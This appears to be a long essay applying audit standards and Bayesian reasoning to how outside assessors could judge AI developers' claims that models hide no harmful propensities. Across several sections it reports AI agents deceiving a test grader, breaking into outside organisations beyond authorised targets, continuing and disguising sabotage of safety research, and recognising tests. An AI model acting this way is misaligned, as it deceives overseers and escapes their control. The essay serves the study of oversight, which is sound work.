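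Suppose an assessor tries a method on ten models, each with a planted fault, and finds eight of the faults. The detection rate is 80 per cent, but the sample is so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. The method might miss more than half of all such faults or hardly any. If the true rate were at the bottom of that interval, the assessor would still find eight or more faults about 2.5 per cent of the time, and if it were at the top, the assessor would find eight or fewer about as often. With 80 faults found out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71 to 87 per cent.

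In the earlier example of the audit risk model, the auditor's tests were allowed to miss no more than one error in ten. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting that standard, an assessor would have to find all of 29 planted faults, since a method that truly detects 90 per cent of faults would find all 29 only 4.7 per cent of the time.

Those 29 faults need to be different from one another. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 896 times with each set of tools, but on only 14 behaviours. The repeated runs measure precisely how often it finds those 14, but are much weaker evidence of how often it would find a different behaviour. The trial by Marks and colleagues has the same limitation, since all four teams investigated the same model.

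### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

A detection rate for planted faults is useful to an assessor only if it indicates how well the method finds faults that nobody planted, and it may not. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that the faults they planted may be too easy to find. They used brief, narrow training to instil each behaviour, and earlier research found that such training changes a small and recognisable part of a model's internals. A tendency that emerged gradually over months of ordinary training might be spread more widely. Researchers also can't plant faults they haven't thought of.

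Frequency is probably a bigger difference. Sheshadri and colleagues checked that their models clearly showed the planted behaviours in scenarios designed to bring them out. The break-ins in Anthropic's tests happened in one run in 23,500. An investigator that has a few dozen conversations with a model would almost certainly miss something that rare.

On the other hand, natural faults may be easier to find because nobody has trained the model to hide them. Sheshadri and colleagues added that training because their models would otherwise confess when asked. No one has reported such training for OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI says they were "highly explicit" in their written reasoning about trying to deceive the test's grader. The evidence was plain once OpenAI searched that reasoning, but it had been missed because nobody was searching for it at the time.

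Researchers could respond to these objections by planting faults in many different ways and relying on the worst result, which would mean quoting 22 per cent from *AuditBench* rather than 51. This is a sensible precaution against well-hidden faults, but it does not help with rare ones. For those, researchers would have to plant behaviour that appears only once in thousands of conversations and see whether assessors find it within a realistic budget.

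Researchers could answer this more directly by using models with natural faults that have already come to light. OpenAI has kept copies of its internal research model in restricted storage, and Anthropic has discussed giving METR access to the models in its incidents. Researchers could mix these with models that have no known incidents and ask assessors to identify the faulty ones using only the methods that developers apply before release. This would measure false alarms as well as detections. But the sample would be tiny. Five models took part in the break-ins at outside organisations, and even if the assessors identified all five, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate would extend down to about 48 per cent.

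## Making an independent estimate or range

A detection rate describes a method, but an assessor also has to judge a particular model. One way to do this is to make a separate estimate and compare the developer's claim with it, as auditors do with accounting figures under paragraphs 28 and 29 of ISA 540.

### When auditors make their own estimate

The guidance in AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 540 Auditing Accounting Estimates and Related Disclosures* (2022), the Australian edition of the standard, lists situations that suit an independent estimate. The company's earlier estimates may have been inaccurate, its controls may be weak, events since the year-end may contradict its figure, or the auditor may have access to good alternative data.

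Auditors can use a different model from the company's, run the company's model with other assumptions, hire a specialist, or look at comparable assets. They can also estimate only part of the figure, such as a default probability that a bank's provision mainly depends on.

Under paragraph 28, auditors must test their own figure as thoroughly as they would test management's. An auditor who replaces the company's discount rate has to show that the new rate is appropriate. An assessor's tests of an AI model should get the same scrutiny as the developer's.

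The auditor's estimate can be a single figure or a range. A single figure works best when the reasonable outcomes lie close together. Any difference between it and management's figure is a misstatement. If the auditor uses a range, management's figure is acceptable anywhere inside it, and the misstatement for a figure outside is the distance to the nearest end. Auditors seem to follow this rule in practice. *The Effects of Uncertainty and Disclosure on Auditors' Fair Value Materiality Decisions* found that, when deciding on corrections, auditors measure from the nearest end of their range rather than its midpoint.

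### What may enter the range

Before 2018, auditors had to narrow their range until they considered every outcome in it reasonable. The old guidance added that a range no wider than performance materiality was ordinarily narrow enough. (Performance materiality is a figure below materiality, which leaves room for small errors that add up.)

Auditors used to start with a wide range and remove amounts they could not defend. The IAASB dropped this approach because the old standard did not explain what made an outcome reasonable, so auditors could end up with a range that was too wide. Under paragraph 29 of the new standard, auditors may include "only amounts that are supported by sufficient appropriate audit evidence" and that they consider reasonable under the accounting rules.

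Auditors do not need separate evidence for every amount in the range. If the evidence shows that both ends are reasonable, it also supports the amounts in between.

### An impairment test

Suppose a company owns a toll bridge, which its books value at 160 million. It expects the bridge to bring in 10 million next year, after costs, and expects that amount to grow by 2 per cent a year for ever. It discounts future cash at 8 per cent a year. The present value is next year's cash divided by the difference between the two rates:

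10m ÷ (8% − 2%) = 167m

A buyer would pay less than 167 million, so under IAS 36 the company compares the 167 million with the book value and concludes that it does not need to write anything off.

The auditor looks at borrowing costs, similar businesses and traffic forecasts, and finds that the evidence supports any discount rate from 8 to 9 per cent and any growth rate from 2 to 3 per cent.

| | 2% growth | 3% growth |
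|---|---|---|
| 8% discount rate | 167m | 200m |
| 9% discount rate | 143m | 167m |

The auditor's range therefore runs from 143 million to 200 million. If materiality is 3 million, the range's width of 57 million is about 19 times that amount. At the lower end, the company would have to write off 17 million, and at the upper end it would write off nothing.

But the two rates may not vary independently. Higher inflation tends to raise both toll income and interest rates, and if the two rates each rise by one percentage point, the value is still 167 million. Evidence that they move together would narrow the range far more than a slightly better forecast of either one.

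To narrow the range to 3 million, the auditor would have to know the gap between the two rates to within about a tenth of a percentage point. No traffic forecast for the distant future is that precise. Under the current guidance, a range may be several times materiality, especially when materiality is based on a measure such as annual profit. For the bridge, materiality might be based on one year's profit, while the valuation depends on decades of tolls.

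If the range is very wide, the auditor should first reconsider whether the evidence is good enough. If it is, the auditor then considers whether the company's disclosures convey how uncertain the figure is and the range of possible outcomes. They would not if the company disclosed only "no impairment". It would be better to explain that the bridge's value would fall below 160 million if the discount rate rose above 8.25 per cent. According to AUASB, if management leaves out disclosures necessary for a fair picture, the auditor may conclude that the accounts are materially misstated. That could happen here even though 160 million is well inside the auditor's range.

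### Whether auditors can give assurance on such figures

When auditors give a clean opinion on the bridge, they are saying that the company's treatment is supportable and that the notes describe the uncertainty fairly. Many readers probably assume the opinion means that the bridge's value is correct to within 3 million, which the auditors are not claiming.

Christensen, Glover and Wood (2012), in *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, questioned whether developments in regulation and standard-setting had together led to demands for more assurance on such figures than auditors could provide. They also discussed changes to accounting and auditing standards that might give readers better information.

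Another article from the same year, *Commentary on auditing high-uncertainty fair value estimates* (2012), proposed more specifically that companies disclose how accurate their past estimates were and how uncertain their current ones are, and that auditors change how they work and what they tell readers. For example, the bridge's owner might publish its traffic forecasts for the past ten years beside the actual traffic. If the forecasts had been too high in nine of those years, readers would learn that the owner tends to overestimate traffic, which a range could not show.

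This proposal seems sensible, but a company could have forecast traffic well for ten years without knowing anything about the next fifty. Auditing standards alone also can't bring about the change, because accounting rules largely determine what companies disclose.

The FRC, the British regulator, reported in its response to the IAASB's review (*ISA 540 (Revised) Post-Implementation Survey*) that some auditors still want guidance on very large estimates whose uncertainty exceeds performance materiality. They also want to know what such estimates mean for the audit report.

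### Estimating the probability of a hidden fault

An assessor could make a similar range for the probability that a model has a hidden harmful propensity. The natural tool is Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. For a model that passes a test, it needs three inputs:

- the prior, which is the probability that the model had the fault before anyone tested it
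- the detection rate, which researchers can estimate by planting faults in other models
- the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models that the test wrongly flags.

The probability that a model has the fault despite passing is:

prior × (1 − detection rate) ÷ [prior × (1 − detection rate) + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate)]

The formula is easier to follow with whole numbers, so this table shows a test of 1,000 models with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. The inputs are invented.

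| Prior | Detection rate | Faulty models that pass | Sound models that pass | Probability that a model that passes is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 1 of 10 | 891 of 990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 20% | 8 of 10 | 891 of 990 | 0.9% |
| 20% | 90% | 20 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 160 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 18% |

The same clean result is compatible with a 0.1 per cent or an 18 per cent chance of a hidden fault, which differ by a factor of about 160. If the developer had agreed not to release a model with more than a 1 per cent chance of such a fault, the range would include both probabilities that allow release and probabilities that rule it out.

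In the last row, passing the test lowers the assessor's probability only from 20 to 18 per cent, because faulty models pass almost as often as sound ones. If the detection rate fell to 10 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate, passing would provide no information.

The false-alarm rate matters more when a model fails. With the inputs in the first row, 108 of the 1,000 models fail, but only nine of those have the fault. A model that failed would still be about 92 per cent likely to be sound, so the failure would be a reason to investigate further.

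### What evidence could narrow the range

The ends of the bridge's range are based on market data and traffic forecasts. An assessor who applied paragraph 29 as strictly could not use a detection rate of 90 per cent without trials to support it. The best set of tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested found only 58 per cent of planted faults. With a prior of 1 per cent, a detection rate of 58 per cent gives a probability of about 0.5 per cent, so the 0.1 per cent in the table would no longer be in the range.

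If better trials established a detection rate between 50 and 70 per cent, the probability would still range from 0.3 to 12 per cent with the same two priors. In the table, changing the prior affects the probability more than changing the detection rate does, and there is much less evidence about the prior.

An assessor might estimate the prior from earlier models. Suppose investigators have examined 20 similar models and found no hidden faults. If their test would catch every fault, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of such models with a fault is about 14 per cent. If it would catch only one fault in five, the bound rises to about 70 per cent. A weak test therefore undermines the prior as well as the result for the new model.

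Experiments on training could provide more direct evidence. Researchers could train many small models with the developer's methods and search them more thoroughly than anyone could search a large commercial model. If none developed a hidden goal, that would support a lower prior, though a larger model might still develop one. Assessors could also check training records. If they found that the developer had accidentally rewarded models for hiding their mistakes, they should raise the prior for concealment.

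None of this is likely to persuade everyone to accept the same prior, but the assessor could report how much the test changes the odds and let readers apply that change to their own prior. With a 90 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate, passing divides the odds of a fault by nine. With a 20 per cent detection rate and the same false-alarm rate, passing reduces the odds by only about a ninth. The bridge owner's note about the 8.25 per cent discount rate works in much the same way, because readers who expect a higher rate can see that they should expect a write-down.

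### UK AISI's tests for sabotage

*Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes measurements that outsiders made with their own tests. Under a collaboration with Anthropic, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7, along with two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

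The institute wrote 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company. It has to complete a whole safety research task, such as changing the behaviour of a hypothetical future model, without human help. The scenarios differ in the purpose and method of the research, and in whether the research threatens the tested model's continued operation. AI graders and human reviewers then looked for sabotage in the transcripts.

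UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage by any of the four models. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of sabotage is about 1 per cent. At that rate, a model that carried out 1,000 such tasks a day could commit about ten acts of sabotage a day.

The result also depends on a judgement by UK AISI, which reviewed by hand the cases that the AI graders had flagged and attributed them to grading errors. It may well have been right, but an assessor would question the same kind of adjustment if a developer had made it. Applying paragraph 28 to the institute would mean asking to read the transcripts of the flagged cases.

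In UK AISI's second test, a separate model produced realistic attempts to sabotage research, and the institute cut these off at various points. It then gave the unfinished work to the tested model as if it were that model's own history. The tested model could continue the sabotage or report and correct the problem.

| Model | Unprompted sabotage found | Actively continued existing sabotage |
|---|---|---|
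| Claude Mythos Preview | None | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 4% |

Only the second test could distinguish between these models. Mythos Preview was also far more likely to disguise what it was doing. UK AISI looked at cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model carried on. Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65 per cent of them, compared with between 5 and 8 per cent for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know what causes the difference.

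Combining the two tests into a range of 0 to 7 per cent would be wrong, because the first measures how often a model starts sabotage and the second how often it continues sabotage already under way. UK AISI regards the second test as less direct evidence, because a model may never encounter a history of sabotage in real use. The second test could still matter at a company where one model takes over another's unfinished work. Models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations the first test does not cover, but the institute says this relationship is unclear.

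To use the first result in Bayes' rule, an assessor would need the test's detection rate, which is how often a model disposed to sabotage research would do so in these 297 scenarios. That rate might be low, because all the tested models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked. UK AISI recommends interpreting its results cautiously for this reason and because the scenarios cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

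### How independent an estimate is

An outsider's estimate may still depend heavily on the company's work. The guidance to ISA 540 allows auditors to use management's own model with different assumptions. This approach is often sensible, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the model itself.

Suppose the bridge's owner has a licence to collect tolls for only 30 years. The formula assumes the tolls continue for ever. At the company's own rates of 8 and 2 per cent, 30 years of tolls are worth 137 million, which is below the bottom of the auditor's range. An auditor who reused the formula could try every combination of rates in the table without discovering the error, but one who built a new valuation from the licence would see it immediately.

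Assessors of AI models face the same choice about how much of the developer's work to reuse.

| What the assessor does | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns the developer's tests | Mistakes in running the tests or reporting the results | Anything the tests cannot detect |
| Keeps the scenarios but replaces the grader | Transcripts that the developer's grader misjudged | Behaviour that the scenarios do not bring out |
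| Writes new scenarios and runs them on a model the developer supplies | Behaviour that the developer did not test for | Differences between the supplied version and the one people use |
| Also examines records of real use | Behaviour that appears only outside tests | Behaviour that nobody has triggered yet |

UK AISI's work belongs in the third row. The institute wrote its own scenarios, but it tested pre-release versions of the two newest models. Developers can change a model after such tests, so an assessor should check what changed before applying the results to the released version.

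Rerunning the developer's tests adds almost nothing to the Bayesian calculation, because a faulty model that passed the first time will probably pass again for the same reason.

Different tests can add evidence, but weak ones add it slowly. The assessor who started with a prior of 20 per cent had a test that detects 20 per cent of faults and has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent. If the model passed five such tests, and their errors were independent, the probability of a fault would fall to about 12 per cent. Getting below 1 per cent would take 28 passes, and a sound model would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 28. One much better test would therefore be more useful than a long series of weak ones.

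### When the company adopts the auditor's figure

An independent estimate can also weaken the audit. The FRC says it has heard of practical difficulties when an auditor calculates a figure and concludes that management's is wrong, because management may then adopt the auditor's figure as its own.

Suppose the auditor values the bridge at 137 million and the company enters that number in its books. The accounts may be more accurate, but nobody at the company has worked out why the old figure was wrong. Next year, the auditor will in effect be checking their own valuation, and management won't be able to defend it or update it when traffic changes.

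When the IAASB revised the standard, some respondents worried that auditors might do management's job. That is why paragraph 27 requires auditors to ask management to do more work first. Under the guidance, auditors should also consider whether they could make an estimate without compromising their independence. Some auditors have told the FRC that they need more help with what should happen after management sees the auditor's figure.

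An AI developer could likewise copy an assessor's conclusion into its system card without doing the analysis. To prevent this, the assessor could ask the developer to write down its own probability, with reasons, before either side sees the other's. This would also keep the assessor from anchoring on the developer's number.

A developer could do more harm by training the next model on an assessor's tests. The model's score would improve even if its tendencies elsewhere stayed the same, and the assessor would lose a useful test.

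Assessors can reduce this risk by keeping some scenarios secret and telling the developer only what kind of behaviour they found. But secrecy makes it harder for the developer to fix the problem and for other researchers to check whether the test was good. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and a sample of scenarios, let a second assessor inspect the rest in confidence, and replace the secret ones after each major release.

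## Looking for bias in the developer's judgements

Every estimate in a set of accounts can be acceptable to the auditor while the accounts as a whole are misleading. If management always picks a figure from the end of the auditor's range that suits it, none of the figures counts as a misstatement, but together they make the company look better than it is. Paragraph 32 of *ISA 540 (Revised)* therefore requires auditors to consider whether management's judgements, "even if they are individually reasonable", are signs of possible bias, which is fraud if management intends to mislead.

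### What auditors look for

Auditors already watch for bias when they test the method, assumptions and data behind each estimate, as paragraphs 23 to 25 require. Paragraph 32 adds a comparison across estimates, because bias may become visible only in a group of them, in the accounts as a whole, or over several years. The guidance gives these examples of warning signs:

- Management changes an estimate, or the method behind it, after deciding subjectively that circumstances have changed.
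- Management chooses significant assumptions or data that produce a figure favourable to its objectives.
- Management's figures suggest a pattern of optimism or pessimism.
- Each figure is reasonable, but the figures keep falling towards the end of the auditor's range that makes the results look better.

Pessimistic estimates can be a warning sign because a company that overstates its costs in a good year can reverse the excess in a bad one, making its profits look steadier than they are.

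### Five reasonable figures

Suppose the washing machine company has five departments that each estimate one cost for the year, and the auditor works out a reasonable range for each cost.

| Cost | Auditor's range | Management's figure | Amount below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty repairs | 14m–18m | 15m | 1.0m |
| Wear on factory machinery | 8m–10m | 8.5m | 0.5m |
| Bills that customers will not pay | 3m–5m | 3.5m | 0.5m |
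| Stock that will not sell | 2m–4m | 2.4m | 0.6m |
| A lawsuit | 4m–8m | 5m | 1.0m |
| Total | | 34.4m | 3.6m |

Lower costs mean higher profit, so all five figures are in the favourable half of their ranges. If management were neutral, and each figure were equally likely to fall in either half, this would happen one time in 32. If materiality is 2 million, no single gap is material, but their total is.

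An auditor with 100 neutral clients would still expect about three of them to show this pattern. The calculation also assumes that the auditor's ranges are in the right place. If the auditor is consistently too pessimistic, so that honest figures land in the favourable half 70 per cent of the time, an honest client would have five favourable figures in a row about 17 per cent of the time.

The inference is weaker still if the figures depend on each other. Unpaid bills and unsold stock both depend on how much consumers spend next year. If one forecast of spending determines both, the auditor has seen only four independent choices, and the chance rises to one in 16. If one forecast determined all five figures, they would all be favourable half the time. If each figure instead had an 80 per cent chance of matching the forecast's direction, all five would be favourable about 16 per cent of the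 time.

The auditor should find out what the estimates have in common and test that directly. In a single year, an unbiased forecast that happens to be optimistic looks the same as a biased one. Over several years the auditor should be able to tell them apart, because unbiased forecasts will sometimes turn out too pessimistic.

The auditor can't add 3.6 million to the company's costs, because an indicator of bias is not itself a misstatement. According to the guidance, the auditor may need to reassess the risks, question management's other judgements more closely, and reconsider whether the accounts as a whole are free of material error. For this company, the auditor might return to the machinery estimate, which they had accepted after a brief check, and ask the engineers for maintenance records. Under paragraph 39, the auditor must also record the indicators and what they mean for the audit.

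### Evidence from goodwill

Research on goodwill suggests that managers tend to make estimates that favour their own interests when nobody can verify them. Goodwill is what a company pays for a business beyond the value of the assets it can list separately. Under SFAS 142, an American accounting standard issued in 2001, companies stopped writing off goodwill in regular instalments. Instead, they estimated its current value and wrote it down only if that value had fallen below the figure in the books. The estimate depends partly on what managers intend to do with the business, and if their forecast proves wrong, they can blame the economy.

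Ramanna and Watts (2012), in *Evidence on the Use of Unverifiable Estimates in Required Goodwill Impairment*, looked for companies whose goodwill had probably lost value. They chose companies whose market value was below their net assets at the end of two consecutive years, before counting any goodwill write-off in the second. They found 124 cases between 2003 and 2006. In 69 per cent of them, the company wrote off no goodwill in the second year.

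Those managers may have had information that investors lacked. The body that wrote the standard had predicted that managers would use their estimates to convey such information. If they did, companies that kept their goodwill intact should have been buying back more of their own shares, and their share prices should have done better afterwards. Ramanna and Watts compared this explanation with the possibility that managers were protecting themselves.

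| | No write-off | Some write-off | Statistically distinguishable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company bought back shares, on balance | 24% | 24% | No |
| Insiders bought shares, on balance | 22% | 18% | No |
| Average share return over the next year | 22.9% | 17.2% | No |
| Annual report scored as unreadable | 78% | 59% | Yes |
| Loan conditions probably counted goodwill | 78% | 63% | Yes |
| Chief executive's pay probably depended on goodwill | 57% | 39% | Yes |

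The evidence did not support the private-information explanation. Companies that avoided a write-off had less readable reports, which one would not expect from managers with good news. These companies were also more likely to have loan conditions or pay arrangements that a write-off could affect. After allowing for other factors, Ramanna and Watts found fewer write-offs under long-serving chief executives, who were more likely to have made the original acquisitions. They found no evidence that fear of a falling share price or of removal from a stock exchange contributed.

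This is reasonable evidence of bias across a group of companies, but it can't establish that any one of them was biased. The sample is small, and the standard of statistical significance was fairly lenient (90 per cent confidence). The paper also acknowledges that other accounting rules could have raised some companies' book values above their market values without any loss of goodwill.

Other work supports parts of their conclusion. Li, Shroff, Venkataraman and Zhang (2011) found no positive market reaction when companies left their goodwill intact, which suggests that investors did not treat the decision as good news. But researchers have rejected the extreme view that companies ignore the standard, so some write-offs do follow the rules. The disagreement is therefore about how much managers' interests affect the timing and size of write-offs, and a bias is still a reason to check even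 when its size is unknown.

### A similar list for developers

A developer's claim that its model has no hidden goal is at least as hard to verify as a company's valuation of its goodwill, and the developer has at least as much to gain from a favourable answer as the company does. The table below applies auditors' warning signs of bias to AI by analogy. Any one of the decisions listed can have a good reason, so an assessor would look for a pattern across them.

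| What the developer does | How it could favour the developer | A legitimate reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drops or redefines a test between releases | The new model would have done badly on the old test. | Models had come to recognise the old test. |
| Changes a threshold as a model nears it | The developer avoids a delay or expensive safeguards. | The threshold was too vague to apply. |
| Chooses which models to compare with the new one | The new model looks better. | Customers are choosing between those models. |
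| Stops testing at a convenient point | The published result comes from a lucky stretch. | The testing budget ran out. |
| Explains awkward findings one by one | Nobody asks what they have in common. | They really do have different causes. |

Stopping tests when the results are favourable can have a large effect. Suppose a developer compares a new model with an old one in ten batches of tests, and the models are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any batch. If the developer runs all ten batches, the new model will finish ahead about 38 per cent of the time. If the developer can stop as soon as the new model is ahead, it can announce a win about 75 per cent of the time. The published scores would be accurate, so a reader would need to know the stopping rule to detect the problem.

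Developers' explanations of individual findings are a growing concern because there are now so many findings to explain. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving their models. An assessor could check whether the developer examines favourable results as closely as unfavourable ones. If its staff re-examine every transcript that a grader flagged but none that the grader passed, their corrections will all favour the model, even if each one is right.

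### Changes that developers have made

The clearest example of a changed commitment is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The original idea, from 2023, was that a developer should not go past certain levels of capability until it had suitable safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

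Anthropic (2026) said it was reinforcing what had worked, improving the policy where necessary, and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap* adds that the new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. It also reports that Anthropic found capability thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected.

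An auditor would recognise the first warning sign on the standard's list, since Anthropic judged that circumstances had changed and the new policy constrains it less. The stated reason, that the threshold was ambiguous, is plausible because different assessors could not apply such a threshold consistently. Ambiguity is a reason to write a clearer threshold, but it does not explain why a decision to pause should depend on competitors. That requires a separate argument about the drawbacks of a pause and whether it would help.

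The rewrite also imposed new duties on Anthropic, which now publishes Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that people can grade it against. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* says the company aims to have credible outsiders review the reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow. But it also notes that the new documents still rely largely on self-reporting, and warns that other developers may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

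The policy mainly concerns capabilities and safeguards, so the rewrite is indirect evidence about Anthropic's claims on propensities. Other decisions are evidence against bias. For example, Anthropic later raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which a company set on reaching favourable conclusions would have been unlikely to do.

Google's record is mixed too. The comparisons that thezvi criticised favoured Gemini 4 Argon, but Google also made its own rules stricter by introducing capability levels that trigger an assessment earlier. Whatever its reason for changing its forecasting method, OpenAI was spared a check on its GPT-5.5 forecasts that could have embarrassed it. It handled the later change to its alignment tests better, by publishing GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions.

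David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. He had overseen reports for 12 major launches and helped draft the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he described a safety approach that begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He also wrote that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it rushed between launches.

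Robinson's criticism is about culture and pace. In the passages that Mint and thezvi quote, he does not accuse anyone of changing a test or moving a threshold. But if he is right about the optimism, it matters to an assessor, because a shared habit of optimism could bias many judgements at once without anyone intending it.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes Robinson as a link between the technical teams and the public rather than a programmer or data scientist, so he is a stronger witness to how OpenAI prepared its reports than to whether the tests were sound. He also told a radio interviewer that releasing models and learning from experience had worked well for chatbots, but that he objected to continuing this way with more capable agents (WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026)). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or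 holds back models when it needs to slow down. Joshua Achiam, who works there, called the core of the criticism correct.

Outsiders can't do the same calculation for these cases as for the washing machine company, because they tend to notice the changes that look bad and don't know how many other decisions each developer made. Three favourable choices would be suspicious if the developer had made only four, but would suggest a rather strict developer if it had made 40.

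### Records an assessor would need

To count the decisions properly, an assessor would need every version of the developer's tests and thresholds, with dates. The dates matter because a threshold changed the day after the first results is much more worrying than one changed a month before them. Discarded results are just as important, including those from tests the developer left out of the system card and runs it stopped early. The assessor would also need records of who made each decision, what they knew about the model's results by then, and which alternatives they rejected.

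OpenAI has begun to give outsiders access to some of these records. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. One of them, Transluce, has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, using the tests, relevant results and safety documents. It will get information about how results affect release decisions only in a follow-up planned for early 2027. Until then, Transluce may be able to identify a weak test but not tell whether anyone chose it because it was weak.

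Another assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so that readers at least know a gap exists.

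Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that assessors would have access equivalent to an employee's, but the agreements give them less. The assessors cannot read internal Slack messages, where staff may well discuss why they changed a test, and none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI says it is balancing deep access against security and confidentiality. Three safety researchers it recently dismissed say the arrangement makes it easy to hide things. They have a grievance against the company, but anyone can check their claim against the published terms.

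### Fixing tests and thresholds in advance

Developers could make much of this checking unnecessary by committing to their choices before they have any results. For each release, a developer could give the assessor a dated list of its tests, the number of runs, the models it will use for comparison, its rules for excluding a transcript, and the result that would count as a failure. The assessor would then notice if the developer moved a threshold or stopped testing early because the results happened to look good.

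For claims about how often a model does something, a commitment made in advance would do more than looking for bias afterwards, because it protects even the first result. An assessor looking for patterns needs to see several decisions before finding one. If a developer made one questionable choice per release and released a major model about every 110 days, the assessor would wait more than a year to see five.

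The list of tests can't be completely fixed. OpenAI built its test of whether models exceed their authorised targets only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a rule against new tests would have excluded one of the most relevant ones. Developers should be free to add tests, as long as they report each result separately so that a batch of easy tests can't raise the average. Before retiring a test, they should run it once more on the new model and publish the result beside the replacement's.

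Commitments also need someone to enforce them. Anthropic wrote its conditions for pausing years in advance and then changed them itself. If an assessor keeps the list of commitments, the developer can still change them, but readers will see both versions and the reason for the change.

SFAS 142 shows the limits of fixed rules. An outside body wrote the goodwill test and every company knew the procedure in advance, but managers still supplied the estimates that determined the result. Similarly, if a developer promised not to release any model with more than a 1 per cent chance of a hidden goal, it would still supply the estimates, and could choose a convenient prior or detection rate to get below the threshold. An assessor would have to compare those choices across several releases to see whether they tend to lower the estimated risk.

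## Weighing the evidence and reporting a conclusion

After these tests, paragraphs 33 to 36 of ISA 540 require the auditor to decide whether the evidence is sufficient and whether the estimate is reasonable. Someone assessing an AI model has to make the same decisions, usually with weaker evidence and no agreed wording for the result.

### Evidence for and against

Auditors check whether their earlier assessment of the risks still holds, whether management has followed the accounting rules, and whether they have enough good evidence (paragraph 33). They must take into account all the relevant evidence, whether it supports management's figure or contradicts it (paragraph 34). They then decide whether the estimate and its disclosures are reasonable or misstated (paragraph 35). They also consider whether readers need disclosures beyond those the accounting rules specifically require (paragraph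 36).

One strong piece of evidence can outweigh several weaker ones, so auditors can't just count the items on each side. Suppose the food company has recorded a provision of 5 million for its lawsuit, and three letters from its lawyers support that figure. The auditor then reads in board minutes that the company has offered the claimants 7 million. The offer probably outweighs all three letters, because a company is unlikely to offer more than it expects to pay. If the lawyers didn't know about the offer, their letters are of little use, and the provision is probably at least 2 million too low.

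A single piece of evidence can matter just as much in an alignment assessment. If a model reasons in one transcript that it should behave well because it is in a test, the assessor has to reconsider every clean result from similar tests.

### The four opinions

An auditor who concludes that the accounts are fair in all material respects gives a clean opinion. Otherwise, the standard ISA 705 provides three alternatives, and the auditor chooses among them based on what is wrong and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

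| | Confined to part of the accounts | Pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts are materially wrong | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for the error | Adverse opinion: the accounts are not fair |
| The auditor lacks evidence that could matter | Qualified opinion: the accounts are fair except for the possible effects of the gap | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |

A problem is pervasive if it affects much of the accounts, or if readers can't understand the accounts without knowing about it. If the washing machine company sets its warranty provision 3 million too low and refuses to correct it, the auditor can point to the error and qualify the opinion. If a bank has understated its loan losses so badly that the correct figure would wipe out its capital, the auditor would probably give an adverse opinion. If a fire has destroyed most of a company's records, the auditor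 would probably have to disclaim an opinion.

ISAE 3000 provides the same alternatives for claims outside finance, so an AI assessor could use them too. An assessor who cannot tell whether a model is hiding something lacks evidence and should qualify the conclusion or disclaim. To reach an adverse conclusion, the assessor would need evidence that the developer's claim is wrong.

### What accompanies the opinion

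Under ISA 701, auditors of listed companies also describe key audit matters, the issues that were most significant in that year's audit. They explain why each one mattered and how they dealt with it. The toll bridge's auditors might explain that the bridge's value depends on a discount rate that nobody can verify, and describe how they tested that rate. But such a description can't replace a qualification, so if they don't have enough evidence about the bridge, they must modify the opinion itself.

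Management still has to disclose the uncertainty, as with the bridge's discount rate. Before signing their report, auditors also ask management to confirm in writing that its methods, significant assumptions and data are appropriate, as paragraph 37 requires. These written representations are necessary evidence but never enough by themselves. Signing them makes it harder for managers to say later that they misunderstood a question, and a refusal to sign is a warning.

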